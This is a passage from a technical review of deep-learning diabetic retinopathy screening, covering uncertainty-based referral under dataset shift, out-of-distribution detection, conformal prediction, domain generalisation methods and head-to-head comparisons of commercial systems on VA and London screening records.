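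For the ordinary network, referral on APTOS was about as useful as choosing patients at random. The network made about 404 errors on the 2,929 photographs. If 70% of the photographs were referred to graders, about 128 errors would remain among the other 879, compared with 121 if the referrals were random.

Mean-field variational inference did much better, cutting the error rate from 15.9% to 7.3%. But its AUC on EyePACS was among the lowest, so a developer without Indian photographs would have had little reason to choose it. Combining several Bayesian networks did not reliably help. An ensemble of three mean-field networks kept an AUC of 0.942 after 70% referral, while an ensemble of three dropout networks fell to 0.623.

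An earlier version of this comparison reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Filos and colleagues used a much smaller VGG-based CNN and found that an ensemble of dropout networks performed best on both EyePACS and APTOS, while mean-field inference got worse on APTOS. The uncertainty method that works best with one CNN therefore may not work best with another, even on the same datasets.

A small sample from the new country can help. The longer 2022 version of *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* used 733 labelled APTOS photographs to choose training settings, but not to train the networks. This significantly improved both accuracy and the quality of referral on the other APTOS photographs.

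The change-of-severity test was more worrying for patients. Every test photograph showed severe or proliferative DR, so accuracy equalled sensitivity and every error was a missed case.

| Method | Sensitivity, no referral | After 50% referral | After 70% referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
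| Mean-field | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Radial | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| Rank-1 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| Function-space | 68.6% | 88.5% | 99.6% |

Because accuracy rises steadily with referral, Band and colleagues conclude that the methods generalise reasonably well. That is true of the ranking, but before referral the ordinary network missed about 900 of the 3,524 eyes, and even Monte Carlo dropout missed about 480. These are gross errors on some of the patients closest to losing their sight. The benchmark doesn't include a network trained on all five grades and tested on the same photographs, so it's unclear how many misses the restricted training caused.

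The ordinary, rank-1 and mean-field networks also assigned low uncertainty to many of their wrong predictions. Mean-field inference was the best single-network method for referral after the change of country, but in this test it missed severe disease with high confidence. The referral rates in the table are somewhat artificial, because a clinic would rank severe cases together with all other patients and might refer far more or far fewer than half of the severe cases.

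### Confident false positives

*Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023) investigated why referral fails after the change of country. An earlier workshop talk, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*, described the drops in performance as catastrophic.

The team first reproduced the failure with a ResNet-50 CNN, whose AUC on APTOS was 0.94 without referral but averaged 0.86 over all referral rates. A vision transformer did no better, although the team had pre-trained it on unlabelled photographs from both countries. Its AUC was 0.95 without referral but averaged 0.82.

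Srivastava and colleagues then compared the uncertainty of different kinds of error. Missed cases on APTOS mostly had high entropy, so referring high-entropy cases tended to catch them. Many false positives had low entropy, because some healthy Indian eyes received very high disease scores. These eyes remained in the automated group even when the system referred most patients. The pattern was nearly the same in the transformer and the CNN.

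AUC can collapse after referral while accuracy barely changes. Suppose 100 photographs remain, of which 85 show disease and have high scores. Of the 15 that show healthy eyes, 12 also have high scores and only 3 have low ones. Accuracy is 88%. But if the high scores of healthy and diseased eyes are in random order, the AUC is only 0.60, because most of the healthy eyes score in the same range as the diseased ones.

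The change-of-country failure is less dangerous than an AUC of 0.554 suggests, because a confident false positive sends a healthy person to a specialist, who can correct the mistake. This wastes appointments, but the confident misses in the severity test could leave patients with untreated disease.

The simplest remedy they tested, split referral, ranks the predicted-healthy and predicted-diseased photographs separately by certainty and refers the least certain share of each group to a human, using the same percentage for both. If a classifier labels 600 photographs healthy and 400 diseased, a 20% referral rate sends the 120 least certain of the 600 and the 80 least certain of the 400. The other successful remedy, domain-adversarial training, uses unlabelled APTOS photographs to discourage the network from relying on features that distinguish the two countries. The table shows results on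 APTOS for the transformer, averaged over all referral rates.

| Method | Average AUC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.868 | 91.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.870 | 93.0% |
| Split referral | 0.964 | 94.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.979 | 96.0% |

Split referral is easy to add because it doesn't change the network. Part of its large gain in AUC probably comes from keeping more true negatives in the automated group, so the smaller gain in accuracy is a better measure of its value. Domain-adversarial training also reduced the average calibration error from 10.4 to 3.9 percentage points, but it requires photographs from the new clinic before training, although these can be ungraded.

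### Non-retinal and unfamiliar images

Selective referral can also fail on pictures that don't show a retina. In *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021) report that a standard DR classifier confidently labels such pictures referable. Their classifier was a VGG-19 CNN trained on 89,413 photographs from Singapore's screening programme.

The researchers set an entropy threshold that flagged 5% of new photographs from the same programme, then applied it to other collections. They also trained a separate VGG-19 network to recognise unfamiliar images, using the Singapore photographs, 25,000 everyday pictures and 1,200 retinal photographs from Kaggle/EyePACS. The training rewarded sharply concentrated outputs for Singapore photographs and spread-out outputs for all other images.

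| Test images | Flagged by the classifier's entropy | Flagged by the separate detector |
|---|---|---|
| STL10, everyday objects | 0.3% | 100% |
| LSUN, everyday scenes | 1.2% | 100% |
| Textures | 1.7% | 97.7% |
| Kaggle/EyePACS, retinas | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| Messidor, retinas | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Mayuri, retinas from a private collection | 6.1% | 21.4% |

The classifier was less likely to flag an everyday picture than a normal photograph from its own screening programme. The detector almost completely solved this problem, but it had been trained on everyday pictures. The test doesn't show whether the detector would recognise an eyelid or a black frame, which a clinic is much more likely to encounter. Many commercial products, however, have a separate image-quality check for such cases.

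The detector also flagged most Kaggle/EyePACS photographs but far fewer from Messidor and Mayuri, which were not in its training data. It seems to have learned what particular other collections look like, rather than how to recognise unfamiliar retinas in general.

Entropy did no better at detecting unfamiliar photographs in the Retina Benchmark. When Band and colleagues used it to separate Indian photographs from American ones, AUCs ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 across the 12 methods and ensembles. An AUC below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar Indian photographs usually had lower uncertainty than the American ones.

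A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar photograph. Nandy's ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.883 on Messidor, not far below its 0.929 on Singapore photographs, so a detector that flagged every Messidor photograph would have sent many correct predictions to human graders. Alternatively, statistical tests on a whole batch of patients can detect a shift even if no single photograph stands out.

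More recent detectors have done well on other kinds of unfamiliar image. *Clinician-Friendly Foundation Models for Ophthalmic Image Diagnostics without Fine-Tuning or Technical Barriers* (2025) tested GlobeReady, a platform built on large pre-trained networks, on 7,257 fundus photographs of 49 eye conditions absent from its reference set. GlobeReady flagged 66.7% to 100% of the photographs of each condition, and 94.6% of 1,066 low-quality photographs. These results are promising, but a system that flagged every photograph would score 100%, so a clinic would also need to know how many ordinary photographs GlobeReady flags at the same threshold.

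### Tests from 2026

Newer studies largely confirm that uncertainty estimates can work on data similar to the training data and fail on other data. Most of these studies use transformers, so they are weaker evidence about CNNs.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) kept the weights of RETFound, a transformer, fixed and trained several kinds of final layer on its output. The uncertainty of one kind should rise as images differ more from the training examples. When trained and evaluated on APTOS, this layer missed 3 of 154 referable cases, and referring the least certain 20% of patients caught all three. Lowering the decision threshold also caught them, but raised false alarms from 30 to 67.

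On photographs from the Chinese DDR collection, the same model missed 616 of 844 referable cases. Referring the least certain 20% of patients, as measured by entropy, caught only 16% of these misses and left 519 in the automated group. A random choice of patients would be expected to catch slightly more. Using the variance of the predictions instead of entropy caught 22%.

A different final layer trained on DDR missed 129 cases, and referral caught 57 of them (44%). So DDR photographs could be ranked by uncertainty to some extent, and training on the new data made a large difference. Mardhani cautions that the APTOS-trained layer was a simplified version of the paper's method, so its failure doesn't rule out the full method.

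A larger benchmark by Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Accuracy*, covers more than 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets and three eye diseases. It also uses transformers with fixed weights. To hold the error rate among automated DR cases to 5%, the best combination of model and method could automate only 6% of the photographs and would have to refer the rest. For glaucoma, it could automate about 61%.

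Jebeli's DR result doesn't mean that uncertainty methods have become worse since 2021. Most of Band's CNNs had error rates below 5% on EyePACS after 50% of cases were referred. Jebeli's models were weaker classifiers, with AUCs of about 0.8 for DR, and the pooled datasets may have used different grading standards. The benchmark is not a strict test of distribution shift, because the test photographs came from many of the same collections as the training data.

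Jebeli and colleagues also found that the spread of an ensemble's predictions identified errors less well than confidence (the highest predicted probability) in all nine combinations of disease and model. But each ensemble consisted of five final layers on top of one fixed network. Such layers share nearly all their features and probably many of their errors, so ensembles of separately trained CNNs could do better.

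#### Prediction sets

A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by outputting several possible grades, such as "moderate or severe". Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true grade at a target rate, such as 90%. In the simplest version, developers run the classifier on graded photographs not used in training and record the probability it assigns to each photograph's true grade. They then find the cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new patient, the set includes every grade whose probability reaches the cut-off.

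The guarantee of conformal prediction requires new patients to resemble those used to set the cut-off. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee fails if either the images or the mix of diagnoses changes.

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) tested this for DR in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*. They trained two CNNs, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer on APTOS, set the cut-offs for the prediction sets on other APTOS photographs, and tested the CNNs on IDRiD. The table shows how often EfficientNet-B0's prediction sets contained the true grade. The target was 90%.

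| Type of set | APTOS | IDRiD | Severe DR in IDRiD | Average grades per set, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.4 |
| Adaptive | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.6 |
| Neighbouring grades only | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.9 |

All three types met the target on APTOS and missed it on IDRiD. With the simple cut-off, the set included the true grade for only about 30% of eyes with severe DR. ResNet-50 did better, at 45.2%. The transformer also missed the target on Messidor-2, where its adaptive sets included the true grade 63.2% of the time.

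Restricting prediction sets to consecutive grades raised ResNet-50's coverage of severe DR on IDRiD from 75.0% to 94.5%, with a 95% target, because a set running from moderate to proliferative must then include severe. But the sets now contained three of the five grades on average, which is often too vague to guide a referral.

Resetting the cut-off using graded photographs from each new clinic can restore the overall guarantee. Jebeli and colleagues used part of their pooled test data for this, and their sets contained the correct answer 86% to 95% of the time, with a target of 90%. But the guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hold even when the sets regularly leave out the true grade in severe cases. A clinic would also need enough severe cases to check that grade separately.

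## Experiments with training methods meant to prevent failure

Domain generalisation tries to prevent errors by training the classifier on known sources in a way that should also work on an unknown one, whereas referring uncertain cases to a human leaves the classifier unchanged. The developer has no images from the new source, not even ungraded ones, as when a company sells a classifier to a clinic it has never visited.

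### Withholding one dataset at a time

The usual test is leave-one-dataset-out. With six datasets, researchers train a network on five, choose its settings using held-back images from those five, and test it on the sixth. They repeat this until each dataset has been the test set once, then average the six scores. Mínguez Monedero, Westhaeusser and colleagues (2024) point out in *RADR* that this average comes from several networks, whereas a clinic gets only one.

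The baseline is ordinary training, which pools all the images and minimises the average error, and it is hard to beat. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains in Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Galappaththige, Kuruppu and Khan, 2023) compared it with 16 special methods on APTOS, Kaggle/EyePACS, Messidor and Messidor-2, using a ResNet-50 CNN throughout. Ordinary training graded 62.7% of images correctly on average. Only one special method did better, at 63.2% (corrected here because the paper appears to have swapped two methods' averages). Another, a domain-adversarial network, raised accuracy on APTOS from 47.6% to 54.4% but lowered it on Messidor-2 from 69.0% to 58.6%.

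Even these modest accuracies overstate how well the CNNs performed. None exceeded 73.2% on EyePACS, where about 74% of the images show no DR, so a program that labeled every image as showing no DR would have done slightly better.

Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta (2026), in *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization*, tested their own method for transformers. It averaged 65.5%, compared with 62.9% for the same transformer after ordinary training. The gain had a p-value of 0.09, so it could be chance. Similarly, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, found that no special method consistently beat ordinary training on chest X-rays from four sites.

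### Varied and altered training images

Training on images from several cameras makes a shortcut such as one camera's tint less reliable, while the lesions stay informative. Mínguez Monedero and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 CNN on EyePACS photographs sorted by camera. The table shows kappa on images from two cameras not used in training.

| Training | Camera D | Camera E |
|---|---|---|
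| One camera | 0.492 | 0.724 |
| One camera, random colour changes | 0.403 | 0.643 |
| One camera, AugMix | 0.346 | 0.584 |
| Three cameras | 0.589 | 0.741 |
| Three cameras, random colour changes | 0.522 | 0.678 |
| Three cameras, AugMix | 0.686 | 0.722 |
| Three cameras, domain-adversarial training | 0.670 | 0.726 |

AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each photograph. When the CNN was trained on photographs from one camera, AugMix and the other method of artificially varying the photographs both made it perform worse on new cameras. Training on photographs from three cameras improved its performance on both new cameras, D and E, although some of the gain may come from having more photographs. Adding AugMix to the three-camera training improved performance a lot on camera D but reduced it slightly on camera E.

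Alterations designed for retinal photographs looked more promising. In *Towards Generalizable Diabetic Retinopathy Grading in Unseen Domains*, Che, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built GDRNet on a ResNet-50 CNN. It randomly changes the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness of training photographs, and adds halos, holes, spots and blur. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of dataset and grade, and learns to match differently altered copies of the same photograph. In a leave-one-dataset-out test on six datasets, GDRNet raised the mean AUC from 0.759 to 0.826. The brightness, colour and sharpness changes alone accounted for about half of that gain.

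However, altering training images, for example by adding blur, does not make up for types of patients missing from the training data. When Che and colleagues trained only on FGADR, a collection with detailed lesion markings, accuracy on other datasets was 5.6% with ordinary training and 7.5% with GDRNet. This is probably because FGADR contains mostly diseased eyes, while most eyes in the large test collections are healthy.

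*AdvBlur* (Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025) adds copies of the training photographs so heavily blurred that no vessel or lesion remains, and trains a ResNet-50 CNN to give each of the five grades a probability of 20% on those copies. In the invented example of a lesion signal *L* and a camera tint *C*, blurring removes *L* and leaves *C*. If the network still grades a blurred copy confidently, it must be using *C*, and training penalises that confidence.

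After training on EyePACS alone, AdvBlur averaged 68.7% accuracy on Messidor, Messidor-2 and APTOS, compared with 65.7% for the domain-adversarial CNN of Mínguez Monedero and colleagues. It did better on Messidor-2 and APTOS but worse on Messidor. When trained only on APTOS or only on Messidor-2, it did worse than an older method, DRGen, which suggests that it needs a lot of data. Its average also dropped to about 57% when Kanagalingam and colleagues replaced the median blur with any of three other kinds, which suggests that the principle behind the method is less simple than it sounds.

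### Converting images to a common style

Another strategy is to make new photographs look like the classifier's training images, without changing the classifier. *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained a ResNet-50 CNN on photographs from one EyePACS camera and a separate conversion network for each of four other cameras. The conversion network calculates a change to add to each photograph. A second network is trained to distinguish converted photographs from real ones, and its feedback moves the conversion closer to the target style. Training also requires that converting a photograph to the other style and back returns the original, which makes the conversion network less likely to add or remove lesions.

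Kappa was 0.877 on the training camera. On the four other cameras, conversion changed kappa from 0.811 to 0.852, 0.737 to 0.781, 0.796 to 0.804 and 0.743 to 0.740, recovering part of the loss on the first two and almost none on the last two. Conversion also requires photographs from each new camera and about 80 hours of computing per camera.

SCR-Net needs no images from the new camera. It is trained on about 20,000 desktop-camera photographs from UK Biobank, a British health study, along with synthetic versions of them in other styles. It extracts the fine edges and dots, which vary less between cameras than colour and brightness do, and rebuilds the photograph around them in a standard style.

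Joseph and colleagues tested SCR-Net in their paired-camera study in southern India, again with an InceptionNeXt-T CNN. The table shows its accuracy against retina specialists' grades on the 555 gradable pairs.

| Training images | Test images | Portable camera | Desktop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Converted | Converted | 69.7% | 78.2% |
| Original and converted | Converted | 79.2% | 79.1% |

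Joseph and colleagues report that mixed training made the CNN less likely to grade healthy eyes in the portable camera's photographs as moderate DR, without lowering sensitivity for advanced disease. It also closed the small gap between the cameras. The gain of 3.3 percentage points amounts to about 18 photographs, and the confidence intervals overlap (72.3% to 79.4% before, 75.9% to 82.6% after). Because both versions graded the same eyes, counting the photographs whose grades changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong would be a more sensitive test.

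It's also doubtful that the conversion itself caused the improvement. The last two rows of the table use the same converted test images, yet accuracy on the portable camera differs by 9.5 points depending on the training images. Without varied training images, conversion made the CNN perform worse. Joseph and colleagues did not test the mixed-training CNN on original photographs. If it had also reached 79% on those, SCR-Net would have worked as a source of varied training images, and clinics could skip the conversion step.

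### Grading only from lesion evidence

A network trained on varied or converted images can still use anything else that predicts the grade. *Look at What Matters*, which a team from Vanderbilt University and the University of Liverpool published in November 2026, restricts what the grade can depend on. The network's backbone, which turns the photograph into features, is a transformer called Swin-T, so the results are not direct evidence about CNNs.

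The network compares each small region of the photograph with a set of prototypes, each a learned list of 128 numbers describing a recurring pattern. It has 14 lesion prototypes and 16 background prototypes, divided between a fine and a coarse scale. At each scale, the network gives each prototype a share of every region based on how closely they match. The shares for a region add up to 1, so the lesion prototypes get only small shares of a region that closely matches normal retina.

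Training uses only the DR grades, without lesion annotations. It lowers the network's lesion responses in photographs with no DR and raises them in photographs with moderate DR or worse. It does neither for mild cases, because a microaneurysm may be too small to detect at the network's internal resolution.

Each lesion prototype then gets a presence score *x* between 0 and 1, the average of its strongest responses anywhere on the retina. The grade depends only on these 14 scores:

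$$z = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{14} w_k x_k, \qquad P(\text{grade} > r) = \sigma(z - \theta_r)$$

The weights *w* and the scale *α* are positive, so more lesion evidence can only raise the grade. The four thresholds *θ* separate the five grades, and *σ* is the sigmoid function.

Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 3 and 5, a prototype for haemorrhages adds 2.0 to *z*, and a prototype for exudates adds 0.6. With *z* at 2.6, the probability of a grade above mild is 0.83 and the probability of a grade above moderate is 0.40. Moderate DR therefore has a probability of 0.43 and is the most likely grade. Without the haemorrhage prototype, *z* falls to 0.6 and the most likely grade becomes no DR.

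The team compared this design with ordinary training and 13 other methods on six datasets, using the same preprocessing and leave-one-dataset-out procedure for every method. The table shows kappa on each withheld dataset for some of these methods, averaged over three random seeds. All of them use Swin-T, including GDRNet and AdvBlur, which originally used CNNs.

| Method | FGADR | APTOS | DDR | IDRiD | Messidor-2 | DeepDRiD | Mean |
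|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.462 | 0.795 | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.740 | 0.710 |
| AdvBlur | 0.434 | 0.811 | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| GDRNet | 0.525 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.715 |
| EvidOrd | 0.449 | 0.841 | 0.777 | 0.724 | 0.819 | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| VREx | 0.454 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.792 | 0.717 | 0.725 |
| Lesion prototypes | 0.551 | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.849 | 0.755 | 0.761 |

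VREx, the best rival, penalises differences in error between the training datasets. EvidOrd combines attention to lesions with an estimate of uncertainty.

Lesion prototypes seem mainly to have made errors smaller. Mean accuracy rose only from 59.8% to 61.8%, and accuracy on DDR fell from 67.9% to 65.4% while kappa rose. Fewer large errors should help prevent catastrophic failure, but kappa does not measure how many severe cases the network still classifies as healthy.

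#### What the prototypes respond to

In the removal tests, the team set presence scores to zero one at a time without retraining. When they started with the prototypes that contributed most to the grade, kappa on DDR and IDRiD reached zero after they had removed seven of the 14. It fell much more slowly when they removed prototypes in random order. The grade therefore depends mostly on a few prototypes. Some dependence on prototypes was guaranteed, because the formula computes the grade from nothing else, and the removal tests can't show that the important prototypes respond to lesions.

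Comparing the responses with experts' lesion markings is a better test of whether the prototypes respond to lesions. On DDR and IDRiD, lesion responses separated regions with microaneurysms from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.85. On FGADR the AUC was 0.53, close to chance, partly because FGADR's experts drew much larger outlines. Allowing for near misses raised it to 0.72, but for haemorrhages the prototypes still did worse than attribution maps from an ordinary network.

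A "lesion" prototype can also learn a feature that isn't a lesion. In the team's experiment with planted markers, reversing the pairing between severity and a marker inside the retina lowered the prototype model's kappa on APTOS by 0.262, compared with 0.179 for ordinary training. Adding the marker to an unmarked photograph changed the prototype model's predicted grade 52% of the time, compared with 24% for ordinary training. Forcing the decision through prototypes makes it easier to inspect, but a shortcut learned as a prototype can affect the grade just as directly as a lesion does.

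Much of the gain also depended on the scoring formula. When the team replaced it with a small, unconstrained network that received the same 14 presence scores, mean kappa fell from 0.761 to 0.715, hardly better than ordinary training. Testing ordinary Swin-T features with the same ordered thresholds would show how much the lesion evidence adds, but that comparison is missing.

Training on degraded copies of images made the network more robust to poor image quality. Blurring the test photographs lowered kappa by 0.053 with ordinary training and by 0.004 with the full prototype method, which trains on blurred, noisy and low-resolution copies. Without those copies, the prototype network's kappa fell by 0.081, more than with ordinary training. The test used the same kinds of damage as the training, so it provides little evidence about robustness to halos or a dirty lens.

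Other designs use lesion evidence but don't require it. *Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) combines a vision transformer with a classifier that uses detected lesions and blood-vessel measurements. In one version, the final prediction comes from whichever model is more confident, so a confidently wrong transformer can override the lesion evidence. The lesion and vessel classifier alone averaged 63.7% accuracy across four datasets, about the same as ordinary transformer training in the comparison by Galappaththige and colleagues.

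### Do the gains survive a fair comparison?

Most of the published gains shrink when someone else runs the method. GDRNet's large published advantage over ordinary training fell to 0.005 of kappa in the November 2026 comparison, and its mean accuracy was slightly lower. AdvBlur had no advantage. DRGen's published average accuracy on Messidor, Messidor-2 and APTOS was 69.1%, but Galappaththige and colleagues got 58.5% when they reran it.

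Weak baselines are one reason. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 CNN graded 44.4% of APTOS images correctly in Che's test and 69.7% in the 2026 comparison. The training datasets differed somewhat, but the 25-point difference is far larger than the gain from almost any special training method. Image size may have contributed. The 2026 comparison used photographs 1,024 pixels across, while Galappaththige and colleagues used photographs 224 pixels across, and their ordinary CNN scored 47.6% on APTOS.

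Tuning can also create false gains. If researchers try 50 settings and keep the one that does best on the withheld dataset, they have used that dataset to choose the network, so it is no longer unseen. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues therefore chose settings using only the training sites or a separate validation site. They cite earlier work on artificial images in which most of the special methods' advantage disappeared when settings were chosen this way.

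The prototype team followed the rule of choosing each network using images from the training datasets, and its gain of 0.036 over VREx is much larger than the variation between seeds, about 0.006. But the team also reran all the competing methods itself, and rebuilt several of them, including AdvBlur and EvidOrd, without public code. Developers usually know best how to tune their own method, so a group with no competing method needs to confirm the gain.

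A better mean does not guarantee a better result on the worst dataset. FGADR was the hardest dataset for every method, and six of the 13 competing methods did worse on it than ordinary training did. These six included VREx and EvidOrd, the two with the highest means. A developer choosing by the mean would have picked VREx over GDRNet and got a kappa 0.071 lower on FGADR. Lesion prototypes were an exception, and their largest gain over ordinary training was on FGADR. But they still graded only about half of its images correctly, and their kappa of 0.551 was well below the 0.755 or more they reached on every other dataset.

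### Datasets that are not really unseen

A withheld dataset is a fair test only if the network hasn't already learned from its images. Messidor-2 extends the original Messidor collection and reuses many of its photographs, yet Galappaththige, Urooj, Banerjee and their colleagues all treat the two as separate sources. When they withhold one, they leave the other in the training set, so the network can be tested on photographs it was trained on.

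The overlap between Messidor and Messidor-2 may have inflated some scores. After training on EyePACS alone, the transformer of Galappathththige and colleagues reached 50.5% on Messidor and 62.2% on Messidor-2. Training on all three datasets other than the one being tested raised these to 64.8% and 72.4%, but on APTOS, which has no related collection, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 51.7%. DRGen showed no such gain on Messidor-2, so the overlap doesn't always help. The November 2026 comparison avoids the problem by using only Messidor-2.

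Pre-training can cause the same problem less visibly. GDRNet and AdvBlur start from CNNs pre-trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, which are unlikely to overlap with retinal datasets. *Look at What Matters* doesn't state what data its Swin-T was pre-trained on, though the standard version also uses ImageNet. The risk is greater for Banerjee and colleagues, who adapt MedGemma, a Google model pre-trained on medical images, including retinal photographs. Their reported accuracy of 83.2% on EyePACS is far above the other methods', but it would mean much less if MedGemma's training data included EyePACS photographs.

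The SCR-Net study has the clearest separation between training and test data. Its conversion network was trained on British photographs and its classifier on EyePACS, while the test photographs came from patients whom Joseph and colleagues recruited for the study in 2022.

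## Comparisons of commercial systems on screening records

Screening programmes buy finished products whose networks and thresholds they usually can't change. Researchers can compare several products by running them on a programme's stored photographs and checking the output against the human grades on file. Companies publish little about how their products work. The two largest comparisons do not separate CNNs from other designs, so their results describe commercial DR software in general.

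### Seven algorithms on veterans' photographs

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The records contained 311,604 images from 23,724 patients, who made 34,901 screening visits in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. All seven algorithms were already in clinical use or had regulatory approval somewhere. The companies knew the camera model, the image format and the VA's referral rule, and could adjust their software before submitting it.

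Each system received every photograph, regardless of quality, and gave a single result per visit, either refer or don't refer. The VA refers patients with any DR, even mild, and patients whose photographs are ungradable. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the original VA grades.

VA graders also make mistakes, so experts regraded 735 of the visits without seeing the original grades. Measured against the experts' grades, the VA graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only algorithm G was statistically indistinguishable from the VA graders on both measures. Algorithms E and F were more sensitive (92.7%) but less specific than the graders, while algorithm A was more specific (90.0%) but less sensitive.

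The VA graders caught every gradable case of moderate or worse DR in the regraded visits. Algorithms E, F and G did about as well, but A, B and C did significantly worse, and algorithm A flagged only 74.4% of proliferative cases. That percentage and its p-value are consistent with 11 misses among 43 cases. The sample is small, but each miss was a gross error. Ophthalmology 360's *Variations in specificity, safety amongst AI algorithms for diabetic retinopathy screening delay clinical use* summarises an earlier conference version of the study, in which the algorithms failed to refer between 0.9% and 33.6% of proliferative cases. Those rates would mean between 2 and 72 misses among the 215 proliferative visits in the final dataset.

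### Unreadable photographs counted as disease

The overall sensitivities are harder to interpret, because most of the visits that counted as referable did not show advanced disease.

| VA grade | Visits | Share of referable visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3,321 | 39.2% |
| Moderate | 805 | 9.5% |
| Severe | 263 | 3.1% |
| Proliferative | 215 | 2.5% |
| Ungradable | 3,861 | 45.6% |

A system that flagged every patient with DR but cleared every ungradable visit would have a sensitivity of 54%. The algorithm with the lowest sensitivity in the study, 51%, may have graded many photographs that the VA graders had rejected, so its score doesn't show that it missed half the disease.

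Eyenuk (2021), which makes EyeArt, raised this objection in a commentary and identified its product as algorithm G. It calculated that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 99.4% for mild or worse DR and a specificity of 85.2% once ungradable results were no longer counted as positive, but this covers only 542 of the 735 regraded visits. Since EyeArt's sensitivity was 80.5% with ungradable visits included, nearly all its misses must have been visits that the experts judged ungradable and EyeArt cleared. EyeArt may have read some dim photographs correctly, or it may have cleared retinas that nobody could see, which would be a catastrophic failure.

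Eyenuk also pointed out that the VA's camera, a Topcon TRC-NW8, was outside EyeArt's US clearance, which covered two Canon models. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, later cleared EyeArt for use with the Topcon NW400, but not with the VA's model. EyeArt still did well on the VA's camera. A camera mismatch might explain why some other algorithms did badly, but readers can't check this without knowing which products they were.

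FDA clearance for one camera is little evidence of how a product performs on another, so it doesn't justify Eyenuk's further claim that cleared products need no more testing of this kind. Eyenuk also has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Fixed thresholds limit the comparison too. The software gave only yes-or-no answers, so Lee and colleagues could not calculate an AUC or try other thresholds. Algorithm A may have ranked patients about as well as E and F but used a stricter threshold. Ophthalmology Times' *AI algorithms* (2020) reports that algorithm B had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity than the VA graders, so its threshold can't fully explain its results.

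### Seattle and Atlanta

Lee and colleagues concluded that the algorithms did better in Atlanta. In Atlanta, 90.7% to 98.1% of the patients the algorithms cleared were truly negative, compared with 77.6% to 90.7% in Seattle. However, only 24.8% to 39.1% of the patients they flagged in Atlanta were truly positive, compared with 42.0% to 62.9% in Seattle.

Much of this pattern would appear even if the algorithms worked equally well in both cities, because about 15% of Atlanta visits counted as referable, compared with 30% in Seattle. If an algorithm had a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% in both cities, 96% of its negative results would be correct in Atlanta and 90% in Seattle. For positive results, 41% would be correct in Atlanta and 63% in Seattle.

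Lee and colleagues report that 15% of patients in Atlanta and 30% in Seattle had DR, but both figures include ungradable visits. Without those visits, the figures are 12.3% and 13.7%, so DR was almost equally common in the two cities. Photo quality differed much more. Graders found the photographs ungradable for 16.2% of visits in Seattle and 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely dilated patients' pupils, had extensive training and retook poor pictures.

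Atlanta also had far more proliferative disease (193 visits versus 22) and a much larger share of African American patients (49% versus 12%). The effects of these differences can't be separated using the records, but a clinic can control only dilation and whether photographs are retaken.

### Eight named systems in London

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with named products. The researchers ran eight systems on about 1.2 million images from the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. They analysed 201,438 visits by 126,365 people, including 24,479 visits with referable DR. No company had used the images for training or had access to the human grades.

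The English programme refers patients with moderate-to-severe or proliferative DR, and those with signs of diabetic damage at the macula (maculopathy), even if their DR is otherwise mild. The systems flagged any sign of DR, as well as photographs they couldn't assess. The table shows the share of visits each system flagged, by final human grade. The last column gives approximate figures calculated from the study's published totals.

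| System | No DR | Mild DR with maculopathy | Moderate to severe DR | Proliferative DR | Ungradable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 66% |
| EyeArt | 26.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 95% |
| EyeCheckup | 50.6% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 76% |
| MONA | 4.3% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 37% |
| NEC | 61.4% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 83% |
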